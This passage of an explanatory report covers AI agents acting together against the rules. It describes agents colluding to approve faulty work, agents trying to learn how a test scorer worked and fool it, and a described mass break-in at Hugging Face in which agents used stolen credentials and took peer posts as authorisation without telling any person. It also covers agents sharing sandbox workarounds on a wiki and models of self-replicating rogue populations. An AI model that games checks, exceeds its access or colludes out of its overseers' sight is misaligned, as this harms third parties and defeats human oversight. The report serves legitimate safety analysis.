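|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| 12 | 3 | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| 12 | 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| 24 | 8 | 65.8% | 63.3% |
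| 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 16 | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

The forecasts were always too high, but by at most about 3 points. In an earlier set of runs with 2, 4 and 5 committed agents out of 12, every error was below 1 point. Guessing 65 percent each time would have been off by only about 3 points on average, so these small errors are limited evidence of forecasting skill.

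The effect depends on the committed agents' share of the group, not their number. When they made up half the group, ordinary agents dismissed 67 to 69 percent of the time at every group size. If this held for a million agents meeting at random, a hundred committed ones would change almost nothing. Committed agents also recruited others only weakly. Six of them raised the dismissal rate of the other six by 16 percentage points, or about one extra dismissal at any time.

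When the researchers replaced six committed agents with fresh ordinary ones, dismissals returned nearly to their starting level, at 52.9 percent in groups that had been under pressure for 5 rounds and 53.1 percent in those under pressure for 30. In the fitted model, this happens because a 10-point rise in others' dismissals raises an agent's own rate by less than 10 points, so a disturbance dies out once its source is gone. A response stronger than one for one could let the group settle permanently in a new state. The measured upper limit of the response was 0.90, but its margin of error runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so the data do not quite rule this out.

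The alert in these runs had no clearly right answer. When an explicit rule required escalation, ordinary agents broke it 1.1 percent of the time, and six committed agents who argued their case raised this only to 4.9 percent. The instructions awarded agents 100 points for matching a partner and deducted 50 for differing, which should have made them unusually easy to sway. All the agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and stronger models might resist better or argue more persuasively.

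Collusion lasted much longer in Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026). Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to approve it only after reading the complete log. The logs were always too long for the agents' message channel, so following the rule meant rejecting everything, but the reward usually favoured approval. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, but many of the rewarded pairs learned to approve each other's work anyway. After Cahyono told them the reward had ended, they still colluded in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97 percent with Gemini and 100 percent with DeepSeek.

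Replacing one agent in the pair did not stop the collusion while the reward continued. The new agent rejected work at first, but collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, even though the new agent ran on a different model. It is debatable how sinister this is, since an agent that followed the rule could not have approved anything. When Cahyono let complete logs through, the colluding agents immediately rejected nearly all faulty work.

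The two studies' results probably differ because of memory. Agents in the alert experiment remembered only five meetings, so the attackers' influence soon dropped out of their memory, while Cahyono's agents kept their whole history. In a small pilot that let GPT-6-Luna remember only its latest episodes, collusion lasted only as long as rewarded episodes remained in memory. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Shutting down the leaders of an attempted takeover may therefore not return the remaining instances to normal, especially if those instances keep long records of their work.

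## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a cybersecurity test, and no person told them to cooperate or to attack another company. In the experiments described so far, researchers usually supplied the task, the partners and the means of communication. These agents found one another, chose joint projects and worked on them for days. The attack is therefore the best evidence yet of what many instances can do together when nobody asks them to.

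Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research wrote it after OpenAI let them study the agents' behaviour as outside researchers.

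### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give enough access to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

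OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, some with enough budget to run for days. It left off several safeguards it uses in its products to measure the agents' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in Agensh.

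On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help on an internal server that other agents could reach. Others found it and answered. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each.

OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on this board were among the 198 that no model had solved. If the figure counts each task once, at most 15 of the other 700 tasks were discussed. Most of the agents on the board were therefore stuck, and they may have been more willing to break rules than the tens of thousands that never found the board.

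Within hours, the agents on the board could work out the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", since it expected the scorer to detect this and fail it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

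### The break-in

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other runs of the test, which might show how scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

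That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of the company's machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It is unclear whether losing the coordinators crippled the group, because ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had by then revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

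People were much slower than the agents. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken in, but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later. There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders traced unusual network activity to another such board and decided that the test could continue.

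OpenAI accidentally wiped a board on 6 July, when it rebuilt a server after the agents' activity had caused an outage. A new board appeared two days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping two agents' memories ended their collusion. But much of the OpenAI agents' memory was on a shared server, so stopping the agents that wrote it did not prevent later agents from using it.

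### Delegation and rules

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. By METR's estimate, its share fell from nearly 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent on 11 July.

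This coordinator also influenced agents indirectly, because agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent. Still, around nine in ten assignments came from other agents, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face. Removing this one agent would probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

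The agents also developed rules for avoiding duplicate work and protecting shared tools. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal, and some files had a named owner. In one case, a file the team needed was missing and its owner had stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

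The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and took their silence as permission. Agents overwrote one another's work, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. At least 19 did so, though one apparently acted on a signature without checking it. Microsoft's agents had no good way to tell real witnesses from false ones. OpenAI's agents had a partial remedy within five days of the board's first message, but their signatures could prove only that the same agent had written two messages, not that the agent was trustworthy.

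### What the group gained from its members

The clearest example of joint capability is how the agents observed the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so no agent could watch its own scoring. But before submitting, an agent could leave a small program running that would report to the board once scoring began. The first reports showed only that something had read the flag. On 11 July a volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A lone agent could not have used this method, however long it worked, because its run would have ended before the report arrived.

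METR lists other things the agents achieved together, such as building solvable versions of many of the impossible tasks, and thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have matched them. This is METR's judgement, and nobody tested it by giving one agent the same total computing. METR also concedes that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their aims. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

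Several projects depended on agents that risked their own tasks for the group. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could end their runs. One volunteer attempted a risky step, promised to report back and never posted again, and the others used the board to warn against repeating it. One recruiter told a hesitating agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment.

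The volunteers often had little to lose, so their sacrifices are weak evidence of strong loyalty. Many were "poisoned" and expected to fail anyway. One that still had a large budget gave up its run after reasoning that its chances might already be near zero. By contrast, the agent that had proposed the reporting programs removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Agents in a takeover attempt might have more to lose, and we can't tell from this evidence how many would then volunteer. However, METR saw many agents share discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and did not notice any that used others' work without contributing.

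### Why agents joined and which ones refused

METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
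| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is large enough to suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for passing the test, and that few joined mainly out of solidarity.

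The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI describes another that hesitated because it was unsure whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. As with Microsoft's self-spreading message, the agent acted on another agent's request, but here no person had written the request.

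Some agents refused. METR found one that judged the activity malicious and took no part in it. OpenAI quotes others that declined to take part, and says that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. More often, agents joined the attack but refused to do particular things. One avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

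We do not know how many agents refused to join the attack. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began to grow quickly joined it, so at most about 50 did not, and some of those may just have been busy. Most of the other agents that never attacked were absent at the time, so they should not count as refusals.

No agent told a person what was happening. METR's search found three to six that considered doing so. Some saw no way to reach anyone, while others thought reporting was not their job or raised the problem on the message board instead. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues measured in much smaller teams, though OpenAI could have made reporting easier by giving the agents an obvious channel for it.

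### How far to trust the record

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also excluded from their investigation the message boards of May, the later break-in to its own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. It could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted in the report. METR also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

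The data for the main message board are fairly complete. The researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and believed they had found the author of six more. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts, but the cases METR found were obvious tests.

A bigger problem is that nobody could read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often sided with the agents they were reading about. METR cannot rule out that the agents doing the reading lied. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation".

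METR worries that its AI readers may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was and their deception look more innocent. In an estimate of takeover capability, the first error would overstate joint capability and the second would understate propensity. The counts of messages and participants are the most reliable evidence, while the claims about motives and the anecdotes are the least reliable.

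### Pursuit of power or overzealous test-taking

Several early commentators denied that the agents had gone rogue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the agents had pursued the goal OpenAI set for them, but in an unexpected way. The writer Cal Newport argued that systems taking ExploitGym are supposed to hack into servers, and blamed the attack on OpenAI's sloppiness. Experts who spoke to Live Science also warned against interpreting the attack as a sign of a sudden malicious agenda.

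*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes the opposing view that eagerness to succeed can itself lead AIs to seek power. It argues that training on task success gives AIs goals at several levels, including succeeding at the current task and gaining capabilities that make them more successful in general. Cotra, speaking to Axios, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it.

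The August reports address some of this. Newport is right about the skills the test required, but the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and many agents knew Hugging Face was off limits. Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation fits the search for flags and scoring rules, but it fits less well with agents ending their own runs to help others with different tasks. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

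There is little sign, however, that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample connected the attack with the scorer, and the main coordinator seemed to lose interest once Hugging Face's systems appeared to have no link to the test. Agents often tried to get past automatic security checks but rarely discussed hiding from people. They probably sought access as a way to pass the test. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents with a more ambitious goal would have the same reason to seek access and would need more of it.

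The dispute is mainly about propensity, because the motive affects how often such an attack is likely to happen. OpenAI has since tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The same model may therefore be much less likely to attempt an attack in ordinary use, even though it is just as capable of one.

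### Another group on a German wiki

OpenAI agents other than the attackers also set up a message board. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) documents the wiki incident on which Tan and colleagues based their experiment on Schelling points. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

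The agents were taking timed tests of web research, usually with five questions. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others, so answers that other agents had already posted were valuable. The agents pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent reported success with a method 14 minutes after another had posted it. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup with a name starting in ZZZ so that it would last longer.

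Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counted 3,700 distinct names that the agents gave themselves. This is a poor guide to the number of agents, since one agent can use several names. Von Arx and colleagues know less about the agents' motives than METR does, because they could see only the posts, while METR could also read the agents' reasoning.

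They believe this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Reuters that the two cases were unrelated. The tasks were different, and nearly all the wiki activity had ended by 22 June, more than two weeks before the Hugging Face agents set up their board. Because the wiki's questions had answers, the case shows that agents do not need an impossible task to start cooperating against the rules. Time pressure may be enough.

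But two groups of agents from one developer are not fully independent evidence. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run for the model that led the Hugging Face attack. It thinks this came from training agents to work in teams, and similar training may have affected the agents on the wiki. Known cases may also be a small share of the total. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported within a week that volunteers were finding agents' messages on other sites.

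### Lessons from three incidents

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares the Hugging Face attack with two other incidents. Anderson wrote it before METR's findings were public, so those findings offer a partial check on his conclusions.

One of Anderson's other cases is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group split its work into harmless-looking parts and gave them to separate Claude agents. People planned that division of labour, so the case is not evidence of unprompted cooperation. In the other case, from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. This shows that unprompted coordination is not limited to OpenAI's models, though Anderson considers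 the case less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

Anderson concludes that a group can be dangerous even when each member looks safe, and that misbehaviour can spread quickly among similar instances. METR's figures support the second point, since participation rose from 20 to over 90 percent within hours. As he also cautions, agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged an existing tendency. He recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard that can be to arrange.

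Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His reasons are that an agent with a large goal needs more help, that ambitious goals may spread because they give agents a reason to recruit, and that shutdowns will leave behind the most persistent groups. He calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed, and later reports do little to change that assessment. The agents' projects became more ambitious, but nearly all still served the modest goal of passing a test.

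Finally, he describes a trade-off in training. Developers want agents that work well in teams, but the same training may teach them to defer to any group they come across. Agents trained to resist outside influence may instead fight over conflicting tasks or become harder for people to correct. Anthropic's agents have already had such fights on a shared server.

### What the attack measures

The estimated propensity of agents to act together in this case depends heavily on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, which is a cautious reading of "tens of thousands", about 6 percent used the board and 3.5 percent joined the attack. Among agents already on the board when the attack took off, over 90 percent joined. Most of the gap comes from agents that never found the board. We cannot assume that they would have joined at the same rate, because many had solvable tasks and no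 reason to look for help.

Recruitment was also far more effective than in the experiment with security alerts, where committed agents made up half the group but won over few of the others. This is probably because the Hugging Face agents already had the same goal. A hostile instance would find it harder to recruit others if it asked them to abandon their goals, and this case doesn't show how many would agree.

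The attack gives a minimum estimate of the agents' joint capability. Several hundred agents carried out the attack in a few days while pursuing a test score, against defenders who were not expecting them and with OpenAI's usual monitoring of agents' reasoning switched off. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, although it improved that system knowing how the attack had happened. Agents could achieve much less against alert defenders, or much more with a larger group and more time.

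The case also does not show how much the agents gained from cooperating and how much from having more computing power. Individual agents made the most important discoveries at Hugging Face, and a single agent with a large enough computing budget might have made them all eventually. The board let hundreds of agents search at once and build on each discovery within hours, and that speed matters when defenders may soon respond.

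All the attacking agents came from two models made by one developer, and they faced the same test with access to the same server. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether agents from rival companies, working for different users, would find one another or agree on anything. Cotra later used the incident in a forecast, which a later section covers, but anyone generalizing from these agents to the world's AI population has to make assumptions about whether such agents would coordinate.

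The group was also limited in size. It grew because OpenAI kept launching agents that could find the board, and shrank when their runs ended. The incident has since inspired a mathematical model of how large a population of agents that start copies of themselves must be before it can keep growing.

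## The Harvard–NTT model of a critical population size

A group of AI agents that would die out at one size might grow without limit at a larger size, even if none of its agents became more capable. Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, of Harvard University and the company NTT Research, derive this result from a mathematical model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026). The model describes agents that take over computers, or steal access to them, and use them to run more agents. Such agents form a rogue deployment, meaning instances that keep running without permission from whoever is responsible for them. The critical population size is the number of agents above which a rogue deployment would grow instead of dying out.

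Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory. They argue that a threshold could exist, but they don't claim that any current population is close to one. Nobody has yet observed growth of this kind.

### Counting the population

Population size in the Harvard–NTT model is the number of units. A unit is a running AI system, with its tools, memory and computing budget, that can help add further units. Copying an AI model to a new server doesn't add a unit until the copy is running and can take part in the next attempt to add units. A controller and its helpers count as one unit if they act as one system, so a unit may contain several instances.

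New units can come from stolen access keys for a paid AI service, from hijacked computers running a freely downloadable model, or from a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems. Agents can also recruit other agents that are already running. Under this definition, the group behind the Hugging Face attack was a growing population, even though OpenAI had launched every agent in it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
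|---|---|
| N | Number of units |
| τ | Average length of one attempt to add units (one round) |
| q | Chance that a unit's attempt succeeds when it works alone |
| p(N) | Chance that a joint attempt by N units succeeds |
| κ | Average number of units added per existing unit after a success |
| μ | Fraction of units lost in one round |

Units are lost when they run out of computing budget, lose their access, or when someone finds them and shuts them down.

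### Agents that work alone

Suppose each of the N units tries to add units by itself. In one round they add κqN units on average and lose μN, so the population changes by

N × (κq − μ).

The population grows if each agent's success rate, q, is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. If each success adds one unit (κ = 1) and defenders remove 20 percent of units per round (μ = 0.2), the population grows only if q is above 20 percent. At a success rate of 19 percent, a population of a million agents would shrink by 1 percent per round, and so would a population of a hundred, because gains and losses are both proportional to the population size, N.

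If agents never cooperate and the other assumptions hold, an evaluator can test one agent and apply the result to any number of them.

### Agents that work together

Now suppose the N units make one joint attempt per round, and a success adds κN units. The change per round becomes

N × [κp(N) − μ].

The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If larger groups succeed more often, a group can exceed p_crit simply by being larger.

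To find out how p(N) might rise, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, most of which lead nowhere. They assume that searching slightly deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth, at a rate ρ. Each extra level also multiplies the number of paths by B, which makes the work grow exponentially with depth. Together, these assumptions make the chance of failure fall as a power of the work done. If N units do N times as much useful work as one, then

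p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N ÷ N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ ÷ ln B.

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group and p_ref is its success rate. The collaboration gain, β, measures how fast the chance of failure shrinks as the group grows. Doubling the group multiplies that chance by 2^(−β), so for β = 0.035 each doubling reduces it by only 2.4 percent.

Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

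N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

There is no threshold if κ is less than or equal to μ, because even certain success would not replace the losses.

Some evidence suggests what shape this curve has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents complete more steps of a cyberattack as they use more tokens, with roughly equal gains from each doubling. Agensh's pass rates also rose with group size. But neither result measures how often a group succeeds in adding members.

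Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect. An Allee effect occurs when animals do better in larger groups, and it is strong if a population below a certain size dies out. In 1932 W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Biologists have studied similar thresholds as a way to keep gene-edited species from spreading. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also uses population models from ecology, to derive three indicators of risk from AI.

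### From 16 agents to 463

In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. A group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, growth requires 20 percent, and β is 0.035. The formula gives

N_crit = 16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

The laboratory would see a population that cannot sustain itself. A single agent would look even safer, with a success rate below 1 percent. But 500 of the same agents would be enough for the population to grow.

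The authors chose these numbers for illustration, and small changes to them move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.025 | About 1,780 |
| β is 0.069 | About 88 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | About 90 |
| Growth requires 15% success | About 82 |
| Growth requires 25% success | About 2,900 |
| Growth requires 50% success | About 315 million |

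The two other values of β are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. They fitted β separately at five levels of reasoning effort. In its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2 percent with one agent and 74.3 percent in a setting that runs four agents by default, and it also plotted results for 16 agents.

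These fits are weak evidence. Each uses three group sizes, and the one-agent score fixes the start of the curve, leaving only two points to determine β. OpenAI does not report how many trials it ran. The fitted values also go up and down as reasoning effort increases (0.025, 0.044, 0.043, 0.027 and 0.069), which may be noise. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the same method gives values from 0.113 to 0.328. Using these values in the example would put the threshold between 23 and 45 agents.

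Writing an exploit is also only one part of adding a working agent. A single agent succeeds at writing one about 70 percent of the time, far above the 10 percent in the example, and nobody knows whether β would be the same for a task that agents usually fail. Naam's doubts about large groups of agents imply that β is very small. If β were 0.01, the threshold would be about 2.1 million.

The rows for μ/κ, the success rate that growth requires, are the most striking because defenders can influence that rate. Raising it from 20 to 25 percent makes the threshold six times as large. At 50 percent, the threshold is well above 171 million agents, the most that the world's chips could run at the end of 2027 according to Li and Bye. So when collaboration gains are small, faster shutdowns may protect people better than limits on group size. But a small lapse in defence would lower the threshold just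 as sharply.

### When agents get in one another's way

The example assumes that 463 agents do 463 times as much useful work as one. Real groups repeat work and spend effort on coordination, so Crawley and Tanaka also examine three less favourable cases, with the other numbers unchanged.

Suppose useful work grows only as N^0.72. The threshold rises from 463 to 1,714. Mathematically, this is the same as multiplying β by 0.72, which gives 0.0252, so the answer is close to the one for β = 0.025 in the table. An estimate of β from real groups already includes these losses, and evaluators should not subtract them again. (By the authors' fitted curves, 16 agents used about 4.5 times as many tokens as one on SEC-Bench Pro and about 7.4 times as many on BrowseComp.)

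If every result has to pass through one coordinator, that bottleneck eventually stops useful work from increasing as more agents join. When useful work levels off on a scale of 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550, not much higher than before, but the agents' chance of success never exceeds about 23 percent, however many there are. If β were below 0.026, their chance of success would never reach 20 percent, and a population of any size would shrink. The lowest fitted value of β for SEC-Bench Pro is just below that limit.

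This case shows how much the main result depends on the formula for p(N), in which failure becomes arbitrarily rare as the group grows, so any group would reach p_crit at some size as long as κ is greater than μ. Some real computers may have no usable flaw, like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and adding agents would not help against them. If too many targets were of this kind, there would be no critical population size.

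With congestion, extra agents eventually reduce the total useful work. The population then grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. A group of 1,000 would expand to about 2,610 and stay there, since a larger population would shrink. Crawley and Tanaka point out that this result requires congestion to be unavoidable, which it would not be if surplus agents could stay idle.

### Fragile assumptions

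The equations assume that defenders remove the same fraction of units no matter how large and visible the population becomes, though Crawley and Tanaka accept that larger populations may be easier to detect. Even a small error in this assumption can change the result. In the worked example, doubling the population from 463 raises its chance of success from 20 to 21.9 percent. If each success adds one unit per existing unit, and the larger population loses 22 percent of its units per round instead of 20, it still shrinks.

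The share of agents lost each round could also fall as the population grows. Suppose defenders only have enough staff to remove 100 agents per round. If each agent works alone and has a 10 percent chance of adding another agent each round, a population of more than 1,000 would add more than 100 agents per round on average, which is more than defenders could remove. A critical population size can therefore arise without any collaboration. This weakens the claim that numbers do not matter for independent agents, and it gives evaluators a reason to measure how many agents defenders can remove per day as well as how well agents cooperate.

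Losses also do not always arrive steadily. Agents that share a stolen key or a hosting company may all stop at once if someone cancels the key or the company cuts them off. During the Hugging Face attack, a large share of the agents went silent at the same time. A constant μ leaves out both the risk of simultaneous losses and the steps agents might take to spread that risk across several keys or hosts.

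The assumption about additions matters even more. In the model, a successful joint attempt by 1,000 agents adds ten times as many units as one by 100 agents. This makes sense if the group finds a flaw in widely used software, since every member can then exploit it on a different machine, but much less sense if the group breaks into one data centre with room for 100 agents. If every success added 100 units regardless of the group's size, and the other numbers stayed the same with μ at 20 percent, the population would settle at around 73. Larger groups would succeed slightly more often, but their losses would grow faster than their gains.

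Unlimited growth also needs unlimited computers. Crawley and Tanaka say that κ should fall as machines, keys or recruitable agents become scarce. At Epoch AI's rate of roughly 15 workers per chip, a million agents would need nearly 70,000 chips.

There is a subtler problem with averages. Take the threshold case in which each success adds one unit per existing unit, 20 percent of attempts succeed, and 20 percent of units disappear every round. A success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8, so the average population stays level. But a typical run of five rounds has one success and four failures, which leaves

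1.8 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.74

of the original population. The average holds up only because a few lucky populations become enormous. For the typical population to grow, the success rate has to exceed about 27.5 percent, and in the worked example that takes about 7,800 agents instead of 463. The gap is smaller if each success adds fewer units and losses are lower in proportion. Still, a population slightly above the published threshold could easily die out, while one below it could grow through luck.

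### What replication tests have measured

Estimating a real threshold requires knowing a tested group's success rate, the gain from adding agents, the number of units each success brings, and the loss rate. Published tests of self-replication mostly measure the success rate of a single agent.

RepliBench, published by Black and colleagues in April 2025, split replication into obtaining resources, copying a model out, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running, and scored each part separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 task groups. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, scores on simplified tasks in which a model copies itself to other computers rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

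*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the whole chain, from breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server to setting up a working copy of a model there.

| Attacking model | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
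| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely downloadable model. The percentages exclude runs in which the agent refused. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but a refused run, like a failed one, adds no units. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 72 percent.

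A working copy counts as a unit in Crawley and Tanaka's sense only if it can also help produce the next one. When Air and colleagues used copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack further servers, the success rate fell to 9 percent and then to 6 percent. Those servers had different weaknesses, so the drop does not necessarily mean the copies were less capable. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one server to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction, before the researchers stopped it.

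If these rates held outside the laboratory, rogue agents would hardly need to collaborate to grow in number. Air and colleagues put the time for each replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect a breach. If half of all copies survived for 10 days, about 0.3 percent would disappear per hour. If each agent worked alone, made one attempt per hour and added one copy with each success, the population would grow as long as more than about 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded.

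The success rates almost certainly do not hold outside the tests, because the test servers lacked ordinary defences and the agents knew where to find them. Real agents would have to search for servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have powerful enough chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. Nobody has measured the success rate with that search included. A breach might also attract attention much sooner than usual if the server is busy running an AI.

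Evidence on losses is similarly indirect. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents already inside a computer can install themselves so that they remain there. The agents struggled to do this reliably, and the computer's built-in defences lowered their success further. This suggests that rogue agents would lose many footholds, but the benchmark does not measure how many they would lose per day.

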